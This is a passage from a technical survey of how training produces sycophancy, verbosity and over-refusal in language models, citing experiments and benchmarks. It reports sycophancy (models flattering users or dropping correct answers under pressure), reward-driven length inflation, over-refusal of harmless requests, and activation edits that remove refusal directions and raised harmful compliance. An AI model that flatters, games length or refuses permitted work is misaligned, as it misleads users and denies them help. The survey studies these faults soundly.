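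The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove sycophancy the starting model already had. It also requires a program that can detect agreement during training, and the model might learn to agree in ways the program misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Nobody has shown that the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

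### Sycophancy before RLHF

Keeping sycophancy at its starting level helps only if that level is low, and researchers disagree about whether it is. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) summarise the dispute in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. The blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

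Yao and colleagues argue that researchers have been measuring two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 checkpoints from five open model lineages on multiple-choice questions, with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question. For each question a model answered correctly without the claim, they measured the right answer's lead over the suggested wrong one, in log-odds, and how much the claim reduced that lead.

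A model switches to the suggested answer only if the claim removes its original answer's whole lead over that suggestion. For example, a base model with a lead of 1 will switch if the claim shifts it by 1.5, while a chat model with a lead of 6 will keep its answer if the claim shifts it by 3. Counting changed answers would make the chat model look more independent, though the claim moved it twice as far.

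Every base model responded to endorsements of an answer, and gave more weight to a professor's than to one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Post-training mostly preserved this ranking but made the gaps between sources about two to twenty times as large. Some of the effect isn't deference, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, moved the models at least half as far as a professor's endorsement did.

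Base models gave in to objections much less often than chat models. After a model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that the team could test this way mostly kept their answers. The released chat models dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. In one lineage, Tülu 3, models gave in most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training with DPO reduced the behaviour. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. Preference training therefore doesn't always make a model give in more, and models can learn to give in before preference training begins.

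Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints of 30 open lineages and found that most gave in to pressure even before post-training. Unlike Yao and colleagues, they wrote the assistant's first answer themselves, such as a verdict that it was wrong to put peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend, and then had the user disagree. A model may well give up an answer written for it more easily than one of its own, which could explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

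The meaning of "base model" has also changed. Just before OLMo 3 7B's mid-training, an opposing opinion made the model 24 percentage points more likely to drop its verdict. Within 2,000 steps of mid-training, that effect had grown to 59 points. Recent web text also contains many conversations with chatbots, so a base model trained on it could learn sycophancy that RLHF originally produced in an earlier assistant.

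Post-training increased yielding in some models and reduced it in others, typically by about 11 percentage points between the base model and the final one. The Instruct and Think versions of OLMo 3 7B share a base model, but post-training made Instruct yield less and Think yield more, so the base model doesn't determine how sycophantic the final model will be.

Post-training also largely determines which questions a model gives in on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for the final Tülu 3 8B, starting from its behaviour without pressure. Adding the model's own checkpoint after DPO as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding a sibling model from the same base removed only 19%. Two models that give in equally often on average could thus do so on quite different questions.

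### Users who rate their own conversations

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may like an answer that seems supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the belief, and so think the agreeing answer is correct. When users rate their own conversations, the second reason applies whenever they are mistaken. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on users' own ratings produces more sycophancy than training on independent raters' choices. If so, the thumbs-up reward in the GPT-4o update was particularly risky.

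Nobody has tested the conjecture directly, but there is good evidence about how people rate sycophantic advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. It studies a broader kind of sycophancy, in which the model affirms what a user has done. Across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The team's 2025 preprint also reports results on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Even when the community had decided that the poster did, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

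The preprint describes two of the experiments in detail. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which most human judges had blamed the user, and then saw an AI answer that either affirmed the user or agreed with the judges. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had modified to be either sycophantic or not.

In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, though its advice was not necessarily good for them. The Decoder (2026) reports that participants' belief that they were in the right rose by 25% in the live chats and by 43% to 62% in the hypothetical cases, while their willingness to make amends fell by 10% to 28%.

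If the conjecture were right, we would expect a stronger preference for sycophancy in the live chats, where people were discussing their own behaviour, but the preference was about the same in both experiments. This is weak evidence against the conjecture, because the experiments also differed in the conflicts discussed and the length of the conversations, and participants in the hypothetical experiment had to imagine themselves as the user. A better test would have users and strangers rate the same answers to the same prompts.

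Participants in these experiments saw only one kind of answer, much like a ChatGPT user deciding whether to click thumbs-up. Raters who see two answers side by side may notice that one is empty praise. When Bharadwaj and colleagues showed participants such pairs, the participants chose the more sycophantic answer only about half the time. The two studies used different kinds of questions, but together they suggest that collecting comparisons instead of single ratings might weaken the reward for sycophancy.

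### Rates in 2026 models

Sycophancy has outlasted many other faults of language models. Gubailovsky's Russian-language article *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More* (2026) describes a Stanford study that retested 50 well-known behaviours on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, after about 16 months on average, but three had become stronger, including agreement with users.

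*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) reports sycophancy rates for eight widely used models. A language model plays a user who sends five messages, pressing for a particular answer and adapting to each reply. A second language model then judges whether the assistant gave in, overpraised the user or otherwise let the user's wishes distort its answer. In the 390 conversations designed to test sycophancy, failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4%.

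These figures don't show how often the models are sycophantic in everyday use. The researchers built two versions of each scenario, and when only one made a DeepSeek model fail, they kept that one. They found that 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed most of them. The most common failure was abandoning a sound position under pressure alone, which happened in a third of the conversations on average.

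Telling the models to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made them colder. The team measured coldness in 110 other conversations by checking whether the assistant ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had shared about their feelings and choices. The team then tested a third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, on four models. The table gives the failure rates for two of those four.

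| Model | System prompt | Sycophancy | Coldness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |

The researchers tuned the third prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it might do less well elsewhere. Still, the models could hold a position under pressure without becoming cold, so their ordinary behaviour isn't due to a lack of ability.

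Changing the training has been less reliable. Pulipaka and colleagues say that no training method is yet an established fix, and that sycophancy, like other traits, can persist even after careful filtering of the data.

### What each objective requires

User approval probably requires some sycophancy, at least if the tolerance is small. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the affirming answers by about half a point out of seven, and the GPT-4o update was popular with users before its flattery became notorious. But this compares one sycophantic assistant with one honest one, and the best honest assistant might score considerably higher. Users could rate answers from the accurate and warm prompt, and if those did nearly as well as the sycophantic ones, approval would not require sycophancy. The evidence is also stronger for affirming people's conduct than for endorsing factual mistakes,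 which users may later discover. Ratings collected a month after the conversation might favour the honest answer.

Rater preference does not generally require agreement with false beliefs, since the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured corrections on 60% to 70% of prompts. It may require agreement on some of the others. Suppose a reward model scores the best agreeing answer 0.2 points above the best correction on 35% of prompts, and favours the correction on the rest. Without a KL penalty, always correcting the user would lower the average reward by 0.07. Sycophancy is therefore contingent if the tolerance for lost reward is 0.1, but some of it is entailed if the tolerance is 0.05. To settle the question for a real reward model, we would need its scores for the best answers of each kind. With a KL penalty, the answer also depends on how often the starting model agrees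 with false beliefs.

A model can help truthfully without endorsing a belief it can identify as false. Correcting the belief is more truthful and, as the FIGS results indicate, can still be kind. The only complication is that a model sometimes can't determine the answer, in which case the user's opinion is evidence.

Suppose a model gives its own answer a 60% chance of being right and the only alternative 40%. A professor then chooses the alternative, and she answers such questions correctly 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the professor's answer are (0.4 × 0.9) to (0.6 × 0.1), or 6 to 1. The model should switch, even though the professor will be wrong in one such case out of seven. If the model had been 99.9% sure, it should have kept its answer, because the professor's opinion would raise the alternative's probability to only about 1%.

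The most accurate policy will therefore agree with some false beliefs, but it will be less likely to switch the more confident it is in its own answer. Several chat models don't behave this way. When the user named a wrong alternative after the model had answered, OLMo 2 gave up all of the correct answers it was most confident in, and the Llama 3.1 and Mistral chat models gave up nearly all of theirs. Qwen2.5's chat model gave up only about a quarter.

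## Verbosity

An answer is verbose when it is longer than the task requires, so a 2,000-token solution to an olympiad problem may be concise, while a 200-token reply to a yes-or-no question is probably mostly padding. Training can lengthen answers even when the task doesn't require it. Raters and reward models may score long answers higher, and the formulas that turn rewards into updates may push the model towards longer answers even when the reward doesn't depend on length.

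### A reward for length alone

Early users of RLHF noticed that it made answers longer, but mostly dismissed this as a quirk of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm at the time. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF was due to length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preference data: people's ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes for technical answers on Stack Exchange, and dialogues in which a language model had written one helpful and one unhelpful reply. Training on the WebGPT data increased the average answer from 100 tokens to 230.

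To separate the effect of length from other changes, the team grouped the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Gains among answers of similar length made up only 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, compared with 27% for the dialogues and 53% for the technical answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

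reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

Language models judged the trained models' answers against the starting model's. The table gives the average length and the share of comparisons won. The last column is a baseline that takes the longest of eight answers from the starting model.

| Data | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 230 tokens, 58% | 118 tokens, 56% | 141 tokens, 48% |
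| Stack Exchange | 257 tokens, 58% | 252 tokens, 59% | 249 tokens, 57% |
| Dialogues | 94 tokens, 63% | 98 tokens, 64% | 117 tokens, 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward models. On WebGPT and the dialogues, the baseline produced longer answers than the length-only reward did but won far fewer comparisons, which doesn't fit the explanation that the judges simply liked longer answers. The length-only reward also needed the KL penalty. Without it, the dialogue model's answers grew to 163 tokens and won only 51% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty rules out easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, so the model has to become more descriptive.

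On WebGPT, answers of 118 tokens did nearly as well with the judges as answers of 230, so most of the growth in length was not needed to win their approval. Long answers were probably needed to score well with the reward model, though, because the team tried several ways of limiting length during PPO and all of them lowered the reward. For example, rescaling the rewards shortened the WebGPT answers to 128 tokens. The judges liked these answers about as much as the ordinary PPO answers, but the average reward was −0.05 instead of 0.25.

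The reward model favoured longer answers much more strongly than the raters did. Raters preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, yet reward and length had a correlation of 0.72. The reward model learned little from most pairs, and where it was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, even when raters had preferred the shorter one.

Singhal and colleagues also rebalanced the data so that the longer answer was preferred about half the time. This worked well on the Stack Exchange data, where the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and beat those from ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. On the dialogues, however, the correlation between reward and length hardly changed, and on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. Balancing the pairs seems to help only if they also contain some other clear sign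 of quality.

These reward models are now old. Reber and colleagues tested reward models with edited answers and found a weaker preference for length in later ones. Some reward models now penalise length.

### Length penalties in DPO

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a length penalty. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) therefore builds the penalty into the loss. Suppose the developer wants to maximise the usual KL-penalised reward minus α for every token. Solving the best-policy formula for the reward then gives

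r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + α × length of y + constant

DPO adjusts the model until the difference in r between the two answers explains the rater's choice. If α is 0.01 and the winning answer is 50 tokens longer, length alone adds 0.5 to that difference, so training raises the answer's probability less. If the winner is 50 tokens shorter, length subtracts 0.5, so training raises its probability more. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* reports better results in comparisons that control for length.

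Like the later filter in Olmo 3, the penalty changes the objective, so shorter answers under the penalty don't show that a model could satisfy the original preferences without writing long answers.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes verbosity partly to DPO itself, arguing that its optimisation process is sensitive to length. Models trained with a modified version gave answers 10% to 40% shorter and performed better. If the paper's argument is right, DPO could produce a model with a length bias even from perfectly balanced preferences.

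### Dividing by the length of the answer

Answers often get longer under RLVR too, even though a program assigns the reward. The answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, got steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues found another possible cause in the formula for GRPO, the training algorithm DeepSeek used (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025).

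GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then divides each answer's advantage by the number of tokens in that answer. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1. Each token of a 100-token answer gets a penalty of 0.01, while each token of a 1,000-token answer gets only 0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, it favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger share of the credit.

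Maximising average reward doesn't require dividing by the answer's length. Liu and colleagues derive the direction in which average reward rises fastest, and in that calculation every token has the same weight, however long the answer is. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), drops the division by length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never gets right.

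"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths with each. At first, answers grew along with the reward in both runs. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, but Dr. GRPO prevented this. On benchmark questions, the Dr. GRPO model was about as accurate, and its wrong answers were much shorter. The extra length is therefore incidental to average reward, since a model without it earned about as much. The experiment is less conclusive about the cause of the extra length, because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, one by answer length and one by the standard deviation of the rewards.

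Liu and colleagues also checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided by answer length, although PPO's published formula does not. They suspect the division was carried over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every stretch of text has the same length. Researchers who had seen answers grow longer under PPO had therefore not ruled out the division as the cause.

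If training on wrong answers causes verbosity, a model that never trains on them should not become verbose. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers eventually became much longer. When the team trained the same model only on its own correct answers, right and wrong answers stayed about equally long. But this model solved only 53.6% of the puzzles, compared with 71.4% for GRPO, so it isn't an example of a near-optimal policy without the behaviour. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, likewise found that a 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.2% on a maths competition after training on right answers alone, and 54.4% after training on both right and wrong answers.

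### How much the division matters

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* agrees that GRPO has this bias but considers its effect modest. Right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each GRPO update, so the push towards short right answers roughly offsets the push towards long wrong ones.

The balance is different in group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a later algorithm with the same division. Both algorithms ignore, or "clip", parts of an update that would change the model too much, but GRPO clips single tokens and GSPO clips whole answers. In practice, GSPO discards more wrong answers than right ones, so the right answers dominate and the division favours the short ones. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with each algorithm and kept everything else the same, its answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

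Their correction multiplies each answer's contribution by its length, which cancels the division. With the correction, Qwen2.5-7B's answers averaged 3,940 tokens instead of 2,611, and its average score on maths benchmarks was 41.3% instead of 37.3%. For a larger Qwen3 model, the average length was 11,014 tokens instead of 6,757, and the score was 80.0% instead of 68.0%. Removing the division made answers longer here but shorter in the Dr. GRPO experiment. Both results make sense if the direction of the bias depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate the updates.

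The two groups also measured different things. The offsetting argument is about the overall length of answers, while Dr. GRPO's clearest effect was on the length of wrong answers. Wrong answers could get much longer while the overall average changed little.

The starting model matters too. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO left its wrong answers much longer than its right ones. The lengths of this model's answers to a single prompt had a standard deviation larger than their mean. In a model that DeepSeek had already trained to write long reasoning, the standard deviation was less than half the mean, and GRPO training was stable. Dividing by length makes almost no difference when all the answers to a prompt are about the same length.

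GRPO does not always lengthen answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about sound recordings. Under ordinary GRPO, its answers shrank to almost nothing. With an added reward for good reasoning steps, they grew out of control until the researchers also penalised length. In these runs, the reward evidently affected length more than any bias in the algorithm did.

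### How PPO spreads credit over an answer

PPO can also lengthen answers through the way it assigns credit within them. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from each point in an answer. Each token's advantage then depends on how much that prediction changes after the token and how far the final reward differs from it. A parameter λ controls how much later prediction errors count towards earlier tokens. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that setting λ to 1 gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the advantage, while a smaller λ reduces the noise but relies more on the critic, which may be wrong.

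Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, show how a typical value, 0.95, can favour long wrong answers. Suppose the critic's prediction hardly changes until the end, when the reward turns out to be R lower than predicted. The last token gets the whole penalty, and a token k places earlier gets R × 0.95^k, which is about 8% of R at 50 places from the end and 0.6% at 100. Over a long answer, the penalties add up to about 20R, so the average per token is roughly 20R divided by the length. If R is 1, the average is about 0.2 in a 100-token answer and 0.02 in a 1,000-token one.

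This calculation averages over the tokens of each answer, the same division by length that Liu and colleagues found in PPO code. Without that division, the total would be about 20R at either length. A λ below 1 might still lengthen answers by itself, because the penalty falls mostly on the last few tokens, including the one that ends the answer. A training run with λ at 0.95 and no division by length would separate the two effects.

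Fatemi and colleagues tested whether the reward was responsible for longer answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve in many attempts. Every answer earned −0.5, so writing more did not increase the reward. The answers still grew longer, and PPO's loss fell as they did.

GRPO had the opposite effect when the same model was trained on four unsolvable problems, and its answers soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. When every answer in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty remains, so answers may have shrunk because short ones incur a smaller penalty. The objective doesn't explain this collapse either, because if all answers earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty is the starting model, which wrote thousands of tokens.

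The two teams disagree about why GRPO makes answers longer. Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer has more tokens to add up as well as a larger number to divide by, so dividing by length can't alone explain the growth. They point instead to the final token, since penalising a wrong answer makes the model less likely to stop where it did. But this doesn't refute Liu and colleagues, because the division still prevents the total penalty for a wrong answer from increasing with its length. Both effects could easily be present.

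On problems the model could sometimes solve, answers became shorter as accuracy improved, under both PPO and GRPO. Whether training makes a model more verbose may therefore depend on how many of the training problems are too hard for it. Long attempts at hard problems can still help, because the model occasionally reaches a correct answer by continuing, and training then reinforces that answer.

### Where longer reasoning stops helping

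Some problems need long answers, but comparing the lengths of a model's right and wrong answers is a poor way to find out how long they need to be. One model that Fatemi and colleagues tested on a maths benchmark averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. Harder problems lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, so this difference doesn't show that length causes mistakes.

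Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of three small models, varying mainly how strongly they penalised length, and tested them on the same problems. In most cases, accuracy rose with average answer length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base was right 24.7% of the time with answers of about 6,600 tokens. The version trained without a length penalty was right 19.5% of the time with answers of more than 12,000 tokens. The difference is one or two problems, but the team sampled 64 answers to each problem, and a similar pattern appeared on programming tasks. For the DeepSeek model, the pattern remained when the team doubled the maximum answer length in the tests, so cut-off answers don't explain it.

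As reasoning got longer, the model's most frequent answer to a problem was right more often, even where single answers became less accurate. Single answers got worse because they differed from the most frequent answer more often. Suppose a model's most frequent answer is right on six problems out of ten, it gives that answer 90% of the time, and its other answers are all wrong. Its accuracy is 54%. If longer reasoning makes the most frequent answer right on seven problems but the model gives it only 70% of the time, accuracy falls to 49%.

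The answer depends on how the developer uses the model. If each user sees one answer, the 6,600-token version is better, and accuracy doesn't require the other 5,400 tokens. If a product samples many answers and returns the most common one, the longer version may be better.

There were exceptions. Qwen3-1.7B did as well or slightly better without a penalty. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four maths benchmarks, accuracy rose with length over the whole range for two of the models, from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The shortest versions of that model are therefore not near-optimal, if near-optimal means within five points of the best accuracy. At least among the policies the team trained, high accuracy on these problems requires longer reasoning.

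### What shortening costs

Fatemi and colleagues also tried to shorten the answers of models that already reasoned at length. They gave two DeepSeek models a second round of PPO on just eight maths problems, with no penalty for length. The table gives the results for the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
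|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,842 | 1,965 | 84.2% | 81.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,104 | 6,752 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 7,847 | 2,936 | 70.6% | 69.4% |
| MMLU-STEM | 2,597 | 821 | 40.6% | 53.1% |

Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, and the paper says that accuracy held steady or improved. But the whole improvement came from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points on all three maths benchmarks, and the larger model showed the same pattern.

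More than half of the tokens on MATH-500 are therefore incidental to accuracy if we tolerate a loss of four points. If we tolerate a loss of only one point, we can't tell from this experiment whether they are, because the shorter model trained on only eight extra problems and a more thorough search might find one that is equally short and more accurate. When both models always chose the most probable next token, the shorter one already did better on MATH-500, scoring 81% compared with 70% for the original.

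Shortening answers should reduce accuracy least on problems that a model already solves reliably. Mu and colleagues therefore gave a bonus for shorter correct answers only on those problems. When they limited sampled answers to 8,192 tokens during training, average length on four maths benchmarks fell by 26%, and accuracy stayed close to its original level. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, answers on MATH-500 became 40% shorter, but accuracy there fell from 87.3% to 83.6%.

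Excluding long answers from training can make a model's answers longer. Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem and trained on the eight shortest, a method that other researchers had reported as effective. Answers became longer than in ordinary training, possibly because the model was no longer penalised for long wrong answers.

Maths scores can also miss part of the cost, such as the overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty caused in a chat model.

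## Over-refusal

Two people may ask a chatbot the same question about opening a lock without a key, one because they are locked out and the other because they are planning a burglary. A model given only the question has to treat both alike. Some over-refusal can therefore follow from an objective that penalises both helping with harm and refusing harmless requests. The amount depends on how heavily the objective penalises each mistake and how well the model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

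### When refusing costs less

Suppose that helping with a harmful request costs 9 points, refusing a harmless one costs 1, and a correct decision costs nothing. If a request has a probability p of being harmful, then

expected cost of helping = 9p

expected cost of refusing = 1 − p

Suppose a model loses 1 point for refusing a harmless request and 9 points for answering a harmful one. On average, it loses fewer points by refusing when the probability of harm, p, is above 10%. If 100 requests each have a 20% chance of being harmful, the best policy is to refuse them all, although about 80 are harmless. The expected loss is 80 points, compared with 180 for answering them all. Each request the model answers instead of refusing adds 1 point to the expected loss, so a developer who can tolerate 10 extra points can let the model answer only ten requests. The 90 it refuses still include about 72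 harmless ones.

If the penalty for helping with harm is 3 points instead of 9, the threshold rises to 25% and the best policy answers all 100 requests.

Over-refusal also falls when the model gets better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Keep the penalty at 9, but suppose the model can identify 50 of the requests as harmless with certainty. The other 50 must then include all 20 harmful ones, so each has a 40% chance of being harmful. The best policy is to refuse those 50, which turns away 30 harmless users instead of 80 and still doesn't help anyone do harm.

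The aim of harmlessness doesn't determine how much a model over-refuses. A model that refused everything would be perfectly harmless, and so would one that recognised every harmful request and refused only those.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

The argument above applies to requests that leave real doubt about the user's purpose, but many over-refusals involve no such doubt. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 prompts that are obviously safe but resemble unsafe ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to build a weapon in Minecraft. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts, written by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example from killing a Python process to killing a person. The table shows how the models of 2023 did.

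| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partly refused | Unsafe prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |

Without its system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused fewer than half as many safe prompts, and it still didn't fully answer any unsafe ones. The refusals that disappeared were unnecessary for safety on this test, and they came from the system prompt as much as from training.

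Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to a word like "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. They suspect that such words appeared mostly in harmful contexts in Llama 2's safety data, but Meta has not published the data. The refusals were inconsistent. Without its system prompt, Llama 2 explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers.

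Later models support the view that these mistakes were avoidable. By 2024, Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of the safe prompts properly, according to *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a larger and harder test.

### The trade-off across models

Cui and colleagues had a language model write harmful prompts and then rewrite them as harmless ones that other models might still refuse. Three other language models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused. The team tested 32 models on the hard set and on 600 toxic prompts.

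Models that refused more toxic prompts usually refused more safe ones too. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both rates rank the models in the same order. Successive releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo show the same pattern. Refusals on the hard set of safe prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last release refused only 62% of the toxic prompts.

The same data include a counterexample to the idea that safety requires over-refusal. GPT-4 Turbo also refused 12.7% of the hard set, and it was much safer than the last GPT-3.5 Turbo. A plot of the two error rates can thus show that a model makes avoidable mistakes, because another model makes fewer of one kind and no more of the other. The models that no other model beats in this way form a frontier. They are the best built so far, and a new model could beat them on both error rates.

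The correlation could also arise without a strict trade-off. If developers train on similar data and differ mainly in how cautious they want their models to be, the models that refuse more toxic prompts will also refuse more safe ones. Making a model more cautious can raise both refusal rates, but the ratio between the increases can differ widely between models. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35 percentage points more of the toxic prompts and 55 points more of the safe ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points.

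The refusal rates on the hard set are far higher than users would have experienced, because the team chose prompts that models refuse. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8% of the hard set and 73% of the full one. Some of the refusals may have been correct. The team estimated that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote, or roughly 1,400 of the 80,000, could be toxic. Selecting prompts that several models refused would tend to concentrate the toxic ones in the hard set.

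### Refusals that come from pretraining

Models refuse some requests even before safety training, the most obvious explanation for over-refusal. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models and their chat versions in *Base LLMs refuse too*. The base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average and 3% of harmless ones, while the chat versions refused 90% and 3%. Chat training therefore nearly doubled the refusal rate for harmful requests without raising it for harmless ones. The researchers didn't test borderline requests, where over-refusal is most common.

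LLaMA 1 7B also refused about half of the harmful requests, though its refusals were short and blunt. Its web data predates ChatGPT, so it could not have picked up refusals from ChatGPT's answers online, as later base models might have. Pythia 12B, an older open model, had a refusal rate of 13% in a test reported in the discussion below the post. Developers also filter unsafe text out of pretraining data, which could leave a model with fewer examples of compliance to imitate.

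A KL penalty can preserve these early refusals, like any other habit of the starting model. The fine-tuning data still matter, since refusal was the only behaviour that became rarer when Rosser and Lee filtered them.

Kissane and colleagues also computed a "refusal vector", the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this vector from the base models' activations nearly eliminated refusals in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, but not in LLaMA 1. In Qwen and Gemma, chat training therefore probably strengthened an existing mechanism.

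### Removing false refusals from a trained model

If false refusals have their own vector, a developer might be able to remove them without retraining. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average activations on ordinary requests from those on harmless requests that it tended to refuse. Simply removing the resulting vector from Llama 2 7B raised its compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%, because false and true refusals overlap in the model's activations.

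The team therefore removed the overlap first. Let w be the false-refusal vector and v the true-refusal vector, scaled to length 1. The corrected vector is

w′ = w − λ(v · w)v

If w has a component of 3 along v and 4 at right angles to it, setting λ to 1 leaves only the component at right angles. Setting λ to 0.5 also leaves 1.5 along v, so removing w′ weakens some true refusals too. The table gives the share of requests each model answered before and after the team removed the vector with λ = 1. The harmful requests come from JailbreakBench and the harmless ones from the hard set of OR-Bench.

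| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5% | 5% | 60.9% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 6% | 27.3% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3% | 5% | 14.8% | 65.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2% | 4% | 5.5% | 26.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5% | 5% | 4.7% | 30.5% |

JailbreakBench has only 100 requests, so a two-point increase is two answers. The gains on harmless requests are far larger, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. These models evidently contained the information needed to avoid many false refusals. However, the team took the vector from other prompts in the same hard set, and gains were mostly smaller on tests written differently.

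Lowering λ mainly makes the model less cautious. With λ at 1, Llama 2 7B refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, but at 0.6 it gave instructions. Lowering λ also increased compliance with harmful requests, quickly in three of the four models tested and only slightly in Llama 2 13B.

These edits show that over-refusal doesn't follow from a target such as "answer harmless questions and refuse harmful ones". They don't show whether it followed from the reward models used to train Llama 2, because nobody used those reward models to score the edited models' answers.

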